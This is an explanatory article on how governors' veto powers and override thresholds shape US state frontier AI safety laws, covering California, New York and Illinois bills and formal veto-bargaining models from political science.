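# How governors' vetoes shape state laws on frontier AI safety

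## What happens to a frontier AI bill once it reaches a governor?

Each US state makes its own laws. A bill that passes the legislature goes to the governor, the elected head of the state's executive branch, who can sign it or veto it, which means rejecting it and sending it back. The legislature can still turn a vetoed bill into law by voting on it again, which is called an *override*, but in most states this takes many more votes than passing an ordinary bill, and overrides are rare. A bill therefore usually becomes law only if the governor is willing to sign it.

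Laws on the safety of the most capable AI systems have taken this route since 2024. California, New York and Illinois now have such laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with heavier duties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers release the same systems in those states as in the rest of the country. Congress had not settled on federal rules when New York's governor signed the state's bill in December 2025, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws.

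### What a frontier AI bill asks for

A *frontier AI model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators have mostly defined these models by the money or computing used to train them, which means building them by processing huge amounts of data. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Illinois defines a frontier model as one that both passes a high computing threshold and can do a broad range of complex tasks, according to the plain-language summary in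 ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026).

The bills mix a handful of duties in different proportions.

The most common requirement is a published safety framework, in which the developer explains how it assesses and limits the risk of catastrophe. California's SB 53 requires large developers to post one on their websites (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Developers must also report serious safety incidents to a state agency, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). Illinois adds a yearly third-party audit of the developer's safety practices (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). SB 1047 went further than the laws that followed it on two points. It would have required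 developers to be able to turn off models under their direct control (*Los Angeles Times*, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). It would also have exposed them to a form of legal liability connected with "critical harms" such as cyberattacks or the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

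### From final passage to a decision

After a bill passes, the legislature still has to present it to the governor. In most cases the governor's deadline starts at presentation, so whoever controls delivery has some control over when that deadline falls.

The two most recent frontier laws show how much the time between a bill's passage and its arrival on the governor's desk can vary. The Illinois Constitution requires the General Assembly to present a bill within 30 days of passing it, and courts can enforce the limit. LegiScan lists SB 315 as enrolled, the stage after both chambers have passed a bill, on May 29, 2026, and it went to Governor JB Pritzker on June 26. New York's constitution sets a deadline for the governor to act but not for the bill to reach her (*Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*). The RAISE Act passed both houses on June 12, 2025, but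 reached Governor Kathy Hochul only in December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She signed it on December 19. The constitution gives the governor ten days for that decision, but the delay in sending her the bill left about six months for bargaining.

The governor can sign the bill into law or veto it by returning it, with objections, to the chamber where it started. Some states legally require the objections. The case notes to the Colorado Constitution's *Bills Presented to Governor* (2020) include a 1992 ruling that a governor who wrote only "disapproved and vetoed" on a bill had not validly vetoed it. An earlier Colorado ruling explained that bills go back to the house of origin so that legislators have a proper chance to consider the governor's objections before voting again. Veto messages therefore tend to contain an argument, which the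 next year's sponsors can read.

The governor can also do nothing, in which case the bill usually becomes law without a signature once the deadline passes. Capitol Weekly's *How much time does the California governor have to act on bills?* lists this as the governor's third option, alongside signing and vetoing. It suits a governor who wants neither to endorse a bill nor to block it. None of the main frontier AI bills has become law this way.

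In some states, though, a bill left unsigned near the end of a session lapses, which is called a *pocket veto*. In New York, a bill still unsigned 30 days after the legislature's final adjournment dies, although the same inaction during the session would have made it law. FiscalNote's *State-By-State Guide To Gubernatorial Veto Types* (2016) describes similar rules in about a dozen states, including Massachusetts, Michigan and Minnesota. A pocket veto is worse for the legislature than an ordinary veto because the governor usually doesn't return the bill for another vote.

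The time a governor has to act on a bill varies widely by state. Connecticut's governor has five days while the legislature is in session, and Illinois's governor has 60 days whether or not it is in session. Pritzker could have held SB 315 until late August but signed it after ten days. California's rules are more complicated, and they matter because the state legislature handles so much AI legislation. Under the California Constitution, the governor normally has 12 days. For the many bills passed at the end of a two-year session, just before September 1 of an even-numbered year, the deadline is September 30. For bills on the governor's desk when the recess between the first and second years begins, the deadline is 30 days from the start of the recess. SB 1047 passed in August 2024, so the September 30 deadline applied, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill one day before it.

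### Returning a bill with changes

Some governors, including those of Illinois and Virginia, can also send a bill back with proposed amendments. The two states' procedures differ in ways that affect whether the governor or the legislature has more bargaining power.

In Illinois this power is called the *amendatory veto* and dates from the 1970 constitution. The governor returns the bill with "specific recommendations for change", which legislators can accept by a majority of the members elected to each chamber. The bill then goes back to the governor, and it becomes law once the governor certifies that the accepted text matches the recommendations. Legislators can instead override the veto with a three-fifths vote. If they do neither, the bill dies (NPR Illinois, 2003). A legislature with a majority but not three-fifths must therefore choose between the governor's version and no law. Pritzker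 did not use the power on SB 315.

Virginia's procedure, set out in the state constitution's *Presentation of bills; powers of Governor; vetoes and amendments*, gives legislators a little more room. If both houses accept all of the governor's amendments by a majority of those present, the amended bill becomes law at once. They can insist on the original text with a two-thirds vote. If the governor's proposals are separable, they can also accept some and refuse others, and the partly amended bill then goes back to the governor to sign or veto. Virginia's legislature takes up many returned bills at a reconvened session, held after its regular adjournment. If the governor vetoes a bill that comes back from that session, the veto stands with no override vote, so legislators who refuse the governor's amendments at that point risk losing the bill if the governor won't accept the original text.

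FiscalNote's guide lists amendatory powers in a few other states, including Massachusetts, Montana and New Jersey. The governors of California and New York have no such power. New York has an informal substitute, *chapter amendments*, in which the governor signs the original bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass agreed changes in a second bill. No rule obliges the legislature to keep that promise, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation.

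### Why the item veto matters little here

Most governors also have an item veto, the power to strike out part of a bill and sign the rest. It is nearly useless to a governor who likes a frontier AI safety bill but objects to one clause, because it mostly applies to spending. In California, New York, Illinois, Virginia and Kentucky, it covers items of appropriation, meaning sums the legislature has authorized the state to spend. A frontier AI bill consists almost entirely of duties on private companies, so there is little for the governor to strike.

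Newsom (2024) noted in his veto message that SB 1047 would have created a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee the development of these systems, in addition to imposing duties on developers. A governor who accepted the duties but disliked the board could not have deleted it, and would have had to accept the whole bill or keep the status quo. Even in budget fights, where governors can use the item veto freely, its effect seems small. *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success* (McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan, 2018) describes the research on it as mixed at best, with several studies finding that it gives governors a limited advantage or none.

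### How many votes an override takes

After a veto, the bill returns to the legislature, and both chambers must pass it again by the state's *override threshold*. As of June 2026, that threshold was two-thirds in 37 states, three-fifths in seven and a simple majority in six, according to MultiState. McGrath and colleagues give the same figures, so the counts have been stable for years. The table in the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Inside the Legislative Process* lists Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska, North Carolina, Ohio and Rhode Island as the three-fifths states, and Alabama, Arkansas, Indiana, Kentucky, Tennessee and West Virginia as the simple-majority states. In Alaska, the two chambers vote together in a joint meeting, according to Ballotpedia's *Veto overrides in state legislatures*.

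In a chamber of 100 members, all voting, these thresholds come to 67, 60 and 51 votes. In Kentucky, where 51 votes are enough, the majority that passed the bill can generally pass it again, so a veto serves more to delay the bill and protest it publicly than to block it.

The threshold also depends on whether a state counts all members elected or only those present. If ten of the 100 members are absent, two-thirds of those present is 60 votes, but two-thirds of those elected is still 67, so each absence helps the governor. McGrath and colleagues consider the difference minor in practice because nearly all legislators vote on most roll calls. It could still matter in a close vote, and sources sometimes disagree about which rule a state uses. The National Conference of State Legislatures lists Connecticut as counting members present, but the constitutional text, in 50 Constitutions' *Of the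 Executive Department*, refers to two-thirds of each chamber's members.

The table gives the rules for seven states that have a part in the history of AI legislation or offer a useful contrast. The entries follow the state constitutions, and the last row uses the Kentucky Constitution's section *Signature of bills by Governor*.

| State | Votes needed in each chamber to override | Governor's time to act | If the governor does nothing |
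|---|---|---|---|
| California | Two-thirds of the membership | 12 days; longer at the end of a session year | Bill becomes law |
| New York | Two-thirds of members elected | 10 days, not counting Sundays; 30 days after final adjournment | Law during the session; lapses after adjournment |
| Illinois | Three-fifths of members elected | 60 days | Bill becomes law |
| Virginia | Two-thirds of members present, including a majority of those elected | 7 days; 30 days after adjournment | Bill becomes law |
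| Colorado | Two-thirds of members elected | 10 days; 30 days after adjournment | Bill becomes law |
| Connecticut | Two-thirds of members | 5 days, not counting Sundays and holidays; 15 days if the session has ended | Bill becomes law |
| Kentucky | Majority of members elected | 10 days, not counting Sundays; 10 days after adjournment | Bill becomes law |

These override thresholds apply to ordinary bills. Ballotpedia identifies six states, including Illinois, where the threshold is different for some spending, tax or emergency measures. In Arizona and Oklahoma, emergency status raises it from two-thirds to three-quarters.

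### The main frontier AI bills so far

The record consists mainly of four bills. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) gives the date of the Illinois signing, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the date of New York's follow-up amendments.

| Bill | State | Outcome | Date |
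|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | Newsom vetoed it | September 29, 2024 |
| SB 53 | California | Newsom signed it | September 29, 2025 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Hochul signed it, then signed the agreed amendments | December 19, 2025; March 27, 2026 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Pritzker signed it | July 6, 2026 |

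## How can a veto shape a bill that gets signed?

Of the four bills in that table, governors vetoed one and signed three. Political scientists distrust such counts as a measure of the veto's influence, because legislators who expect a veto can soften a bill before they pass it, leaving no veto to count. The usual way to work out how far they will soften it is with a small bargaining model. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) sets out this model for the US president and Congress, and it applies to a governor and a state legislature with few changes.

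The model comes from research on local budgets. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied officials who propose a level of spending that voters can approve or reject but can't amend. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level already set by law. The officials therefore only need to offer a budget that a majority prefers to the fallback, even if voters would like a different one better. A legislature that sends a bill to a governor is in much the same position, because the governor can accept or reject the bill but not freely rewrite it. Political scientists call this *veto bargaining*.

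### The players and the policy line

Suppose every possible state law on frontier AI falls on a scale of strictness, where 0 is no law and 1 is the law the legislature would write if the governor could not veto it. A law at 0.6 might require published safety frameworks and incident reports, while a law at 1 might also require audits and impose heavier liability.

Each player has an *ideal point*, the policy that player would choose if deciding alone, and judges other policies only by their distance from it. The legislature's ideal point, c, is 1. The governor's, p, is 0.3, so this governor wants a law, but a light one. The *status quo*, q, the policy that stays in force if no bill becomes law, is 0.

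The ideal point of the *override pivot*, the legislator whose vote decides whether an override succeeds, also matters. In a chamber of 100 members, numbered from least to most in favor of strict rules, an override with a two-thirds threshold needs 67 votes. The easiest 67 to win for a strict bill are those of members 34 through 100, so member 34 is the last one the sponsors need and therefore the pivot. The pivot would be member 41 under a three-fifths threshold and member 50 under a simple majority. In the example, the pivot's ideal point, o, is 0.4.

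The legislature first decides whether to pass a bill. If it does, the governor signs or vetoes it. After a veto, the legislature votes on an override. The bill becomes law if the pivot votes yes, and otherwise the state stays at 0. Everybody knows everybody else's ideal point, an assumption political scientists call *complete information*.

### Solving it backwards

To choose a bill sensibly, legislators need to know what the governor will do with it, and the governor needs to know what would follow a veto before deciding. The solution therefore starts with the last move and works backward.

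The override pivot, whose ideal point is 0.4, compares the bill with having no law, at 0. A bill at 0.8 is as far from that ideal point as no law is, so the pivot supports an override for any bill up to 0.8 but none stricter, if ties go in the bill's favor.

For the governor, at 0.3, the same arithmetic gives a limit of 0.6. The governor signs any bill up to that point because it is at least as good as no law. The governor considers a bill between 0.6 and 0.8 worse than no law, but legislators would override a veto. Cameron and McCarty assume that the governor signs such a bill, since losing an override fight presumably does the governor some harm, however small. The governor vetoes any bill above 0.8, and the veto stands.

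The legislature wants to get as close to 1 as it can, so it passes a bill at 0.8 and the governor signs it. When the legislature wants a stricter law than both the governor and the pivot, and at least one of those two wants something stricter than the status quo, the rule for the bill that passes is:

b* = min{c, max{2o − q, 2p − q}}

The term 2p − q is the strictest bill the governor likes at least as much as the status quo. It is as far from the governor's ideal point as the status quo is, but on the other side. The term 2o − q is the same limit for the pivot. The legislature needs the support of only one of them, so it can go as far as the more willing one will accept, which is why the formula takes the "max". It takes the "min" because the legislature has no reason to go past its own ideal point. In the example, 2o − q is 0.8 and 2p − q is 0.6, so the legislature passes a bill at 0.8.

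If everyone knows that legislators won't attempt an override, the pivot drops out of the formula and the bill ends up at 0.6. The rarity of overrides in practice doesn't show that 0.6 is more realistic than 0.8, because overrides never happen in the model either. Even when the threat of one pushes the bill up to 0.8, the governor signs any bill that legislators could force through. Whether the bill ends up at 0.6 or 0.8 depends on what people in the capitol believe would happen after a veto.

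### What changes when the governor changes

The table keeps the legislature at 1, the pivot at 0.4 and the status quo at 0, and moves only the governor.

| Governor's ideal point | Bill if legislators would override when they could | Bill if everyone knows they won't try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | No bill |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

With the governor at 0.5, the legislature gets exactly what it wants. The governor would prefer a law half as strict but finds a law at 1 no worse than none, and the legislature knows this. McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, state more generally that the legislature needn't compromise if its ideal point is closer to the executive's than the status quo is. A governor who wants only moderate regulation can therefore end up signing a much stricter law.

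When the governor's ideal point is between 0 and 0.5, the legislature has to compromise. Leaving overrides aside, each 0.1 shift in that point moves the bill by 0.2, so a modest difference between two governors can produce quite different laws. The legislature concedes only enough to secure a signature, which leaves the governor no better off than with no law. McCarty and Poole take this as a sign that the veto by itself gives little influence. That seems right if the comparison is with no law. But the governor does gain compared with having no veto, since the legislature would then enact a law at 1. For a governor at 0.3, the bill is at 0.6, which is 0.3 from the governor's ideal point instead of 0.7.

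A governor at 0 likes the status quo best and won't willingly sign a stricter bill. If legislators would not override a veto, they pass nothing, because a bill that will be vetoed isn't worth even a small effort. If they would override, they still pass a bill at 0.8, and the governor signs it unhappily. The governor at 0.3 faced the same situation. A signature therefore shows only that the governor didn't think a veto was worthwhile, and the governor may still prefer having no law.

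With complete information, even a patient governor gains nothing by vetoing this year's bill and waiting for a softer one. Suppose the governor wants a law at 0.3, there are two yearly rounds, and the legislature can't override a veto. In the last round the legislature will offer 0.6. If the governor vetoes the first bill, the state has a year without a law and then a year at 0.6. Each is 0.3 from what the governor wants, for a total of 0.6. Signing a first-year bill at 0.6 also puts the law 0.3 away in each year, so the legislature offers 0.6 immediately and the governor accepts. Cameron and McCarty credit the general proof to Primo (2002), who showed that the legislature makes the same offer for any number of rounds, even when one side is more patient than the other. If a veto does win a milder bill a year later, the reason must be something the model leaves out.

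### Why a count of vetoes doesn't measure veto power

The table contains no vetoes because legislators who know exactly what the governor will reject have no reason to send it. Yet the governor's power to reject a bill moved the law from 1 to 0.6 in one case and prevented any law in another. Cameron and McCarty conclude that nobody can infer the strength of the veto from how often executives use it. A governor who never vetoes anything may agree with the legislature about everything, or legislators may be trimming every bill in advance to avoid a veto.

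Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, calls this second possibility the "silent tempering" of legislation and suspects that it matters more than vetoes themselves. Presidents vetoed only about 2 percent of the bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, but that rate is equally consistent with a weak veto and a strong one. The effect is hard to measure because every US president has had a veto, so researchers can't compare presidents who have one with presidents who don't.

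The states offer a partial way around this, because their override thresholds differ. Where a simple majority can override, the pivot is the middle member of the chamber, so o and c are equal and the formula gives c whatever the governor's position. Higher thresholds should pull results toward the governor. McGrath and colleagues tested this on state budgets for fiscal years 1987 to 2011 by measuring the gap between what the governor requested and what the legislature enacted. The gap was $20 to $33 per resident smaller in states that require more than a simple majority, or $96 million to $158 million for a state the size of Alabama.

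The result supports the idea of an override pivot, but it is less informative about Illinois, one of the few states where a three-fifths vote can override a veto. When McGrath and colleagues separated the thresholds, the two-thirds rule had a clear effect, but the three-fifths rule had no statistically significant effect. Researchers can also measure what each side wanted from a budget in dollars, while for an AI bill they would first have to decide how many points of strictness to assign to an audit requirement.

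### The veto favors whoever can live with the status quo

So far the governor has wanted less regulation than the legislature. If the governor instead wants more, with the legislature at 0.5 and the governor at 0.9, the legislature passes its favorite bill, at 0.5. The governor would like a much stricter bill, but a veto would leave the state with no law, which is even further from 0.9. Legislators know this, so they have no reason to take a veto threat seriously, and the result is the same as if the governor had no veto. The veto lets a governor block or weaken a bill, but not strengthen it.

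Kiewiet and McCubbins found this lopsidedness in federal spending in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*. If Congress and the president can't agree on an agency's annual budget, Congress usually passes a stopgap, which customarily holds spending at last year's level or the level in the pending bill, whichever is lower. This low fallback helps a president who wants to spend less than Congress, but not one who wants to spend more. Using data on 43 agencies and programs from fiscal 1948 to 1979, Kiewiet and McCubbins compared presidents' requests with what Congress approved. When the president wanted less than Congress, a 1 percent larger request was associated with about 1 percent more in approved funding. When the president wanted more, it was associated with less than half a percent more.

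Kiewiet and McCubbins judged who wanted less by comparing the request with the final figure, and sorting cases that way could produce the contrast by itself. When they replaced the sorting with an estimated probability that the president was in the stronger position, the contrast remained. The veto record also supports it, since presidents vetoed 18 spending bills in those years and none of them for spending too little. But the model predicts an effect of zero when the president wants more, and the estimate was 0.46. Presidents evidently had other ways of getting money out of Congress.

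In *The Power of American Governors*, Kousser and Phillips tracked 1,088 proposals that governors made in their annual addresses to legislators. Legislatures passed 41 percent of them and enacted a compromise on another 18 percent. A governor can offer legislators appointments, help with campaigns, or a signature on another bill they care about. A model that places one bill on a single policy line leaves out these offers.

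The worse the fallback, the more a proposer can get approved. Romer and Rosenthal imagine a highway department asking voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. Voters will accept a more expensive bridge if the old one is in worse condition, even though that condition is a poor guide to how grand the new one should be. They warn that resetting every agency's budget to zero for periodic review might likewise let agencies extract more money, because legislators could not bear to leave them unfunded.

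Kousser and Phillips use this difference to separate budgets from ordinary policy bills. If a state has no budget, its government may partly shut down and voters blame everyone, so both sides must reach a deal. Kousser and Phillips call this a staring match, in which the governor is roughly the legislature's equal. If an ordinary bill fails, policy stays where it was, and whoever minds that least has more bargaining power.

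In most of the cases discussed, the governor wants change more than the legislature does. Governor John Lynch of New Hampshire asked for an ethics law in 2006. Republican legislators answered with a version that barred lobbyists from volunteering in the executive branch but let them keep buying legislators unlimited meals. Lynch threatened a veto. The law he eventually signed tightened reporting by lobbyists, but kept restrictions on the volunteers and put only minor limits on the meals. He had made ethics a campaign issue and needed a law more than the legislators did.

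With frontier AI bills, the positions have often been reversed. The sponsors want change, and if no bill passes, the state has no frontier AI law, but there is no shutdown and no one misses a paycheck. A governor who finds that tolerable can hold out for a lighter bill, and the sponsors have to decide whether a light law is better than none. The governor's advantage would shrink if going without a law became harder to defend, for example after a serious accident. If such an event moved the governor in the worked example from 0.3 to 0.45, the bill would go from 0.6 to 0.9, even with no prospect of an override and no change in the legislature. The fallback also changes once a state has passed its first law, which matters for the bills expected in 2027.

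### Where the model is too simple

The model's most visible simplification is that it places bills on a single line. SB 1047 combined a shutdown requirement, a form of liability and a new state board, and a governor could like one of these and dislike another. Suppose that legislators care most about incident reporting and the governor mainly objects to liability. Both might then prefer a bill with strict reporting and no liability to one with every provision at half strength, but a single line can't represent that trade. Cameron and McCarty expect most of the basic predictions to hold with several dimensions, provided that each side still acts as one person. The exact position of the final bill depends more on the model's assumptions. Even on one line, the limit of 0.6 assumes that the governor dislikes too much regulation and too little equally. If each step above the ideal point bothered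 the governor twice as much as each step below it, the limit would fall to 0.45.

The model also treats the legislature as one person, usually with the middle member's ideal point, but party leaders decide which bills get a vote, and they may want something different. An override also needs the pivotal member of each chamber, and for a strict bill, the one less keen on strict rules is decisive. Kiewiet and McCubbins found that adding a second chamber leaves the status quo's advantage intact, so this seems a smaller problem than the assumption that policies lie on a single line.

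Evidence from outside budgets is mixed. McCarty and Poole used votes in Congress from 1961 to 1986 to place bills, the status quo and presidents on one liberal-to-conservative scale. They found strong support for the model's basic structure but rejected several of its predictions. They suspect presidents had some control over which proposals Congress took up, or that Congress wasn't sure what presidents would accept.

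Birkhead, Harden and Windett (2023) tested a standard model of this family on the pandemic, a case closer to AI at least in being a new issue. They examined governors' COVID-19 orders and state legislation from 2020 to 2022, when everybody knew fairly well what the existing policy was. Governors' proposals matched the model's predictions, but legislatures' responses did not. The study concerns executive orders more than vetoes, so it isn't a direct test, but it is a reason to be more careful with predictions about legislators than about governors.

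The most problematic assumption is complete information, meaning that legislators know what the governor will accept. Under that assumption there would be no vetoes, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Cameron and McCarty attribute vetoes mainly to legislators' uncertainty about what the executive will accept, which is also why veto threats are useful.

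## Why do vetoes happen if lawmakers can see them coming?

Political scientists disagree about why legislators send governors bills that will be vetoed, which never happens in the full-information model. The legislators may have misjudged the governor, be partway through a longer negotiation, or want the veto. Nearly all the evidence concerns US presidents and Congress, so it applies to governors only as far as the two kinds of bargaining are alike.

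### Gambling on a tough bill

Cameron and McCarty start with a legislature that doesn't know which of two executives it faces. On the strictness scale used earlier, the status quo is 0 and the legislature's ideal point is 1. A moderate governor's ideal point is 0.6, and an extreme governor's is 0.25. "Extreme" here only means far from the legislature. The governor knows their own type, but legislators know only the probability, π, that the governor is extreme, and they can't override a veto.

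The extreme governor signs any bill up to 0.5. By the same arithmetic, the moderate signs any bill up to 1.2, including the legislature's favorite. Legislators can therefore pass a safe bill at 0.5, which either governor signs, or a tough bill at 1, which only the moderate signs.

The safe bill always leaves the law 0.5 short of what legislators want. The tough bill leaves no shortfall if the governor signs it and a shortfall of 1 if the governor vetoes it, so its average shortfall is π, the probability of a veto. The tough bill is worth offering when π is at most one half. If π is 0.4, the governor vetoes the tough bill four times in ten, but legislators still have good reason to pass it because its average shortfall is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the safe bill.

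How much risk is worth taking depends on how much the safe bill gives up. When the moderate would accept the legislature's ideal point, as here, the gamble pays if

π < (c + q − 2e) / (c − q)

where e is the extreme governor's ideal point. With e at 0.4, the safe bill is 0.8 and legislators gamble only if π is below 0.2. With e at 0.1, the safe bill is a feeble 0.2 and they gamble up to 0.8. Cameron and McCarty therefore predict more vetoes when the legislature expects to be further from the executive.

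Gambling on a tough bill can be sensible even when a veto is very likely. Suppose legislators think there is a 60 percent chance that the governor would reject any law, a 25 percent chance that the governor is the moderate type and a 15 percent chance that the governor is the extreme type. A governor who rejects everything would veto the safe bill too, so softening the bill wouldn't help in that case. The tough bill is still the better choice, although it has a 75 percent chance of being vetoed. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, note the same result in an example of their own. So a probable veto doesn't prove that the sponsors were only posturing.

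### Haggling, and vetoes meant to mislead

Legislators often get another chance to pass a bill after a veto. Cameron and McCarty study *haggling*, in which a tough bill is vetoed and a milder one follows, by adding a second round of bargaining. After a veto, bargaining collapses with probability ρ and the status quo stays. Otherwise, the legislature can pass a new bill.

The legislature would like to offer 1 first and retreat to 0.5 only if the governor turns out to be extreme. For that to work, the moderate has to sign the tough bill at once. Signing puts the law 0.4 from the moderate's ideal point. After a veto, the law ends up either at 0.5, which is only 0.1 away, or at 0, which is 0.6 away. The moderate signs if

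0.4 ≤ 0.1(1 − ρ) + 0.6ρ

which means that ρ must be at least 0.6. If the chance of collapse is only 0.3, a veto leaves the moderate 0.25 from the ideal point on average, which is better than 0.4. The moderate then vetoes a bill that is better than no law, in order to pass for the extreme type and get a softer one. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto. With full information it would be pointless.

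Legislators can see this coming too. In the two-governor example, if even the moderate would veto the tough bill, offering it gains them nothing and risks a collapse, so they should start at 0.5. If instead the governor's ideal point could lie anywhere along a range, every bill has some chance of a signature, legislators make concessions in the second bill, and some governors veto strategically in the first round.

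The second round also makes legislators more willing to open with the tough bill. When ρ is at least 0.6, doing so is worthwhile as long as π is at most 1/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.6 that limit is 0.625, compared with 0.5 when there is no second round.

Cameron argues that the chance of bargaining collapsing after a veto depends mainly on how important the bill is. A minor bill rarely returns after a veto, but a major one has powerful advocates who keep it on the agenda. The model therefore predicts that important bills are vetoed and passed again more often, and that their second versions concede less and are more likely to be vetoed. Vetoes of important bills should become rarer at the end of a session, when the executive has no later round in which seeming tough could help.

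An executive's reputation can also carry over from one bill to the next. McCarty's 1997 model, which Cameron and McCarty summarize, predicts a honeymoon in which the legislature is more accommodating because it expects a new executive to veto early bills to build a reputation. The effect should be weak when the two sides mostly agree, as they tend to when one party controls both branches.

Cameron and McCarty report that Cameron's book on presidents from 1945 to 1992 provides substantial support for the haggling model. Wikisum's *Cameron*, an unsigned student summary that warns readers not to rely on it, gives two of the book's figures. When different parties held the White House and Congress, presidents vetoed 20 percent of landmark bills, and Congress made some concession in 80 percent of the vetoed bills it passed again.

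Vetoes can result from bargaining, as they did over housing legislation in 1959. Congress wanted the strongest bill it could get, and it scaled the bill back after each of President Eisenhower's two vetoes until he signed the third version. His budget director said that Eisenhower had never committed himself in advance. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, Gilmour accepts this as a real case of bargaining, though he thinks such cases are uncommon. The veto of SB 1047 was also followed by a milder bill, SB 53, but that sequence can have other causes.

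### Why anyone believes a veto threat

Executives could reduce the uncertainty by saying what they will sign, and they often do. But a governor can make a *veto threat* without giving anything up, and a moderate governor gains if legislators think the extreme type is in office. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. Matthews modeled how much information they can convey in 1989, and Cameron and McCarty present a simplified version of his model.

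Legislators couldn't trust a governor who announced an exact ideal point. If they did, the governor at 0.6 would claim to be at 0.25 and get a bill at 0.5 instead of 1. But they can learn something if the governor chooses between two less precise messages, "I will sign the bill you want" and "I may veto it".

To see how, suppose there is a third possible governor, at 0.8, who prefers a law at 1 to a law at 0.5 and so has no reason to threaten a veto. Suppose also that legislators see a 50 percent chance that the governor is at 0.8, a 20 percent chance of 0.6 and a 30 percent chance of 0.25. Without any messages they pass a bill at 1, because only the governor at 0.25 would veto it and the chance of facing that governor is below one half.

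If the governor speaks first, a governor at 0.8 promises to sign and gets a bill at 1. The other two types threaten a veto. A threat lets legislators rule out 0.8, which raises the chance that they face the extreme type from 30 to 60 percent. Because that is above one half, they pass the safe bill at 0.5, which either of the remaining types signs.

The governor at 0.6 was bluffing, because that governor would have signed the tough bill. The bluff works because legislators can't tell it from the sincere threat of the governor at 0.25. They know that some threats are bluffs, but they still do better by responding, since their average shortfall is 0.25 if they listen to the governor and 0.3 if they don't. If no governor would ever promise to sign, legislators would hear the same message from everyone and learn nothing from a threat.

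Ingberman and Yao proposed a rival theory in 1991, in which a veto threat is a public pledge that would hurt the president to break. They had in mind statements like President Reagan's dare to Congress to send him a tax increase. In their theory, a president who threatens a veto always follows through unless Congress meets every demand.

### What happened after presidents made threats

Cameron and colleagues tested both theories on 443 bills from 1945 to 1992. They used all 162 vetoed bills that were more than minor and a random sample of 281 such bills that presidents signed, leaving out bills that Congress had passed again after an earlier veto. For each bill, they searched presidential papers, congressional histories and newspapers for a veto threat, and checked whether Congress had changed the provisions the president objected to. At least two people coded every bill, and they agreed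 96 percent of the time on threats and 91 percent on concessions.

| What happened before the bill reached the president | Bills | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, no concession | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Threat, some concessions | 63 | 27 | 36 |
| Threat, Congress met every objection | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| No threat | 337 | 244 | 93 |

The table overstates how often threatened bills were vetoed, because the sample contains every veto but only some of the signed bills. After correcting for this, Cameron and colleagues estimate that in about 53 percent of cases a threat led to partial concessions and then a signature. That outcome is possible in Matthews's model but not under the pledge theory.

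The 33 veto threats that won no concessions are a problem for both theories. In 18 of those cases, Congress overrode the veto or came within ten votes of doing so, which suggests that the sponsors were writing their bills to win over the members whose votes would decide an override, not the president. Five others came in presidential election years and had no realistic chance of an override. The remaining ten have no clear explanation.

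Presidents also vetoed 93 bills that they hadn't threatened to veto, most of them fairly ordinary. Of the 52 vetoed bills in the two most important categories, presidents had threatened 33. Congress may well have been unsure whether presidents would veto the other 19, although they could have given private warnings that weren't recorded.

Congress changes bills for many reasons, so a concession that follows a veto threat may not be a response to it. To account for this, *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* (Guenther and Kernell, 2021) compares threatened provisions with similar unthreatened ones. It covers every non-spending bill that presidents threatened in formal written statements and that later reached the president's desk between 1985 and 2016. Congress removed about half of the threatened provisions, a far higher share than in the comparison group. Presidents signed 133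 of the 186 threatened bills.

Of the 844 threatened bills, only those 186 reached the president. Threats probably stopped some of the others, but 58 percent of unthreatened bills that passed one chamber also failed to get through Congress, so threats can't account for most of the failures. Guenther and Kernell also think that threats not only inform the opposition but also help the president's allies see which provisions to fight. Consistent with this, the Senate, where the minority party has more power, gave way more often than the House.

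### Most vetoes surprised nobody

If vetoes come from uncertainty, informed observers should be unsure of a bill's fate when it passes. Gilmour tested this by reading newspaper reports from around the day each vetoed bill cleared Congress. He covered six Congresses between 1987 and 2000, each facing a president of the other party. He excluded minor bills and those with no coverage, which left 78 vetoes.

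Reporters or other observers had called 30 of these vetoes certain or expected, and the president had threatened another 17 without any sign of wavering. Thirteen were uncertain, and three came as a surprise. Congress had passed the other 15 bills with enough votes to override a veto, or did override it. So in 47 cases, or 60 percent, Congress passed a bill that had practically no chance of becoming law.

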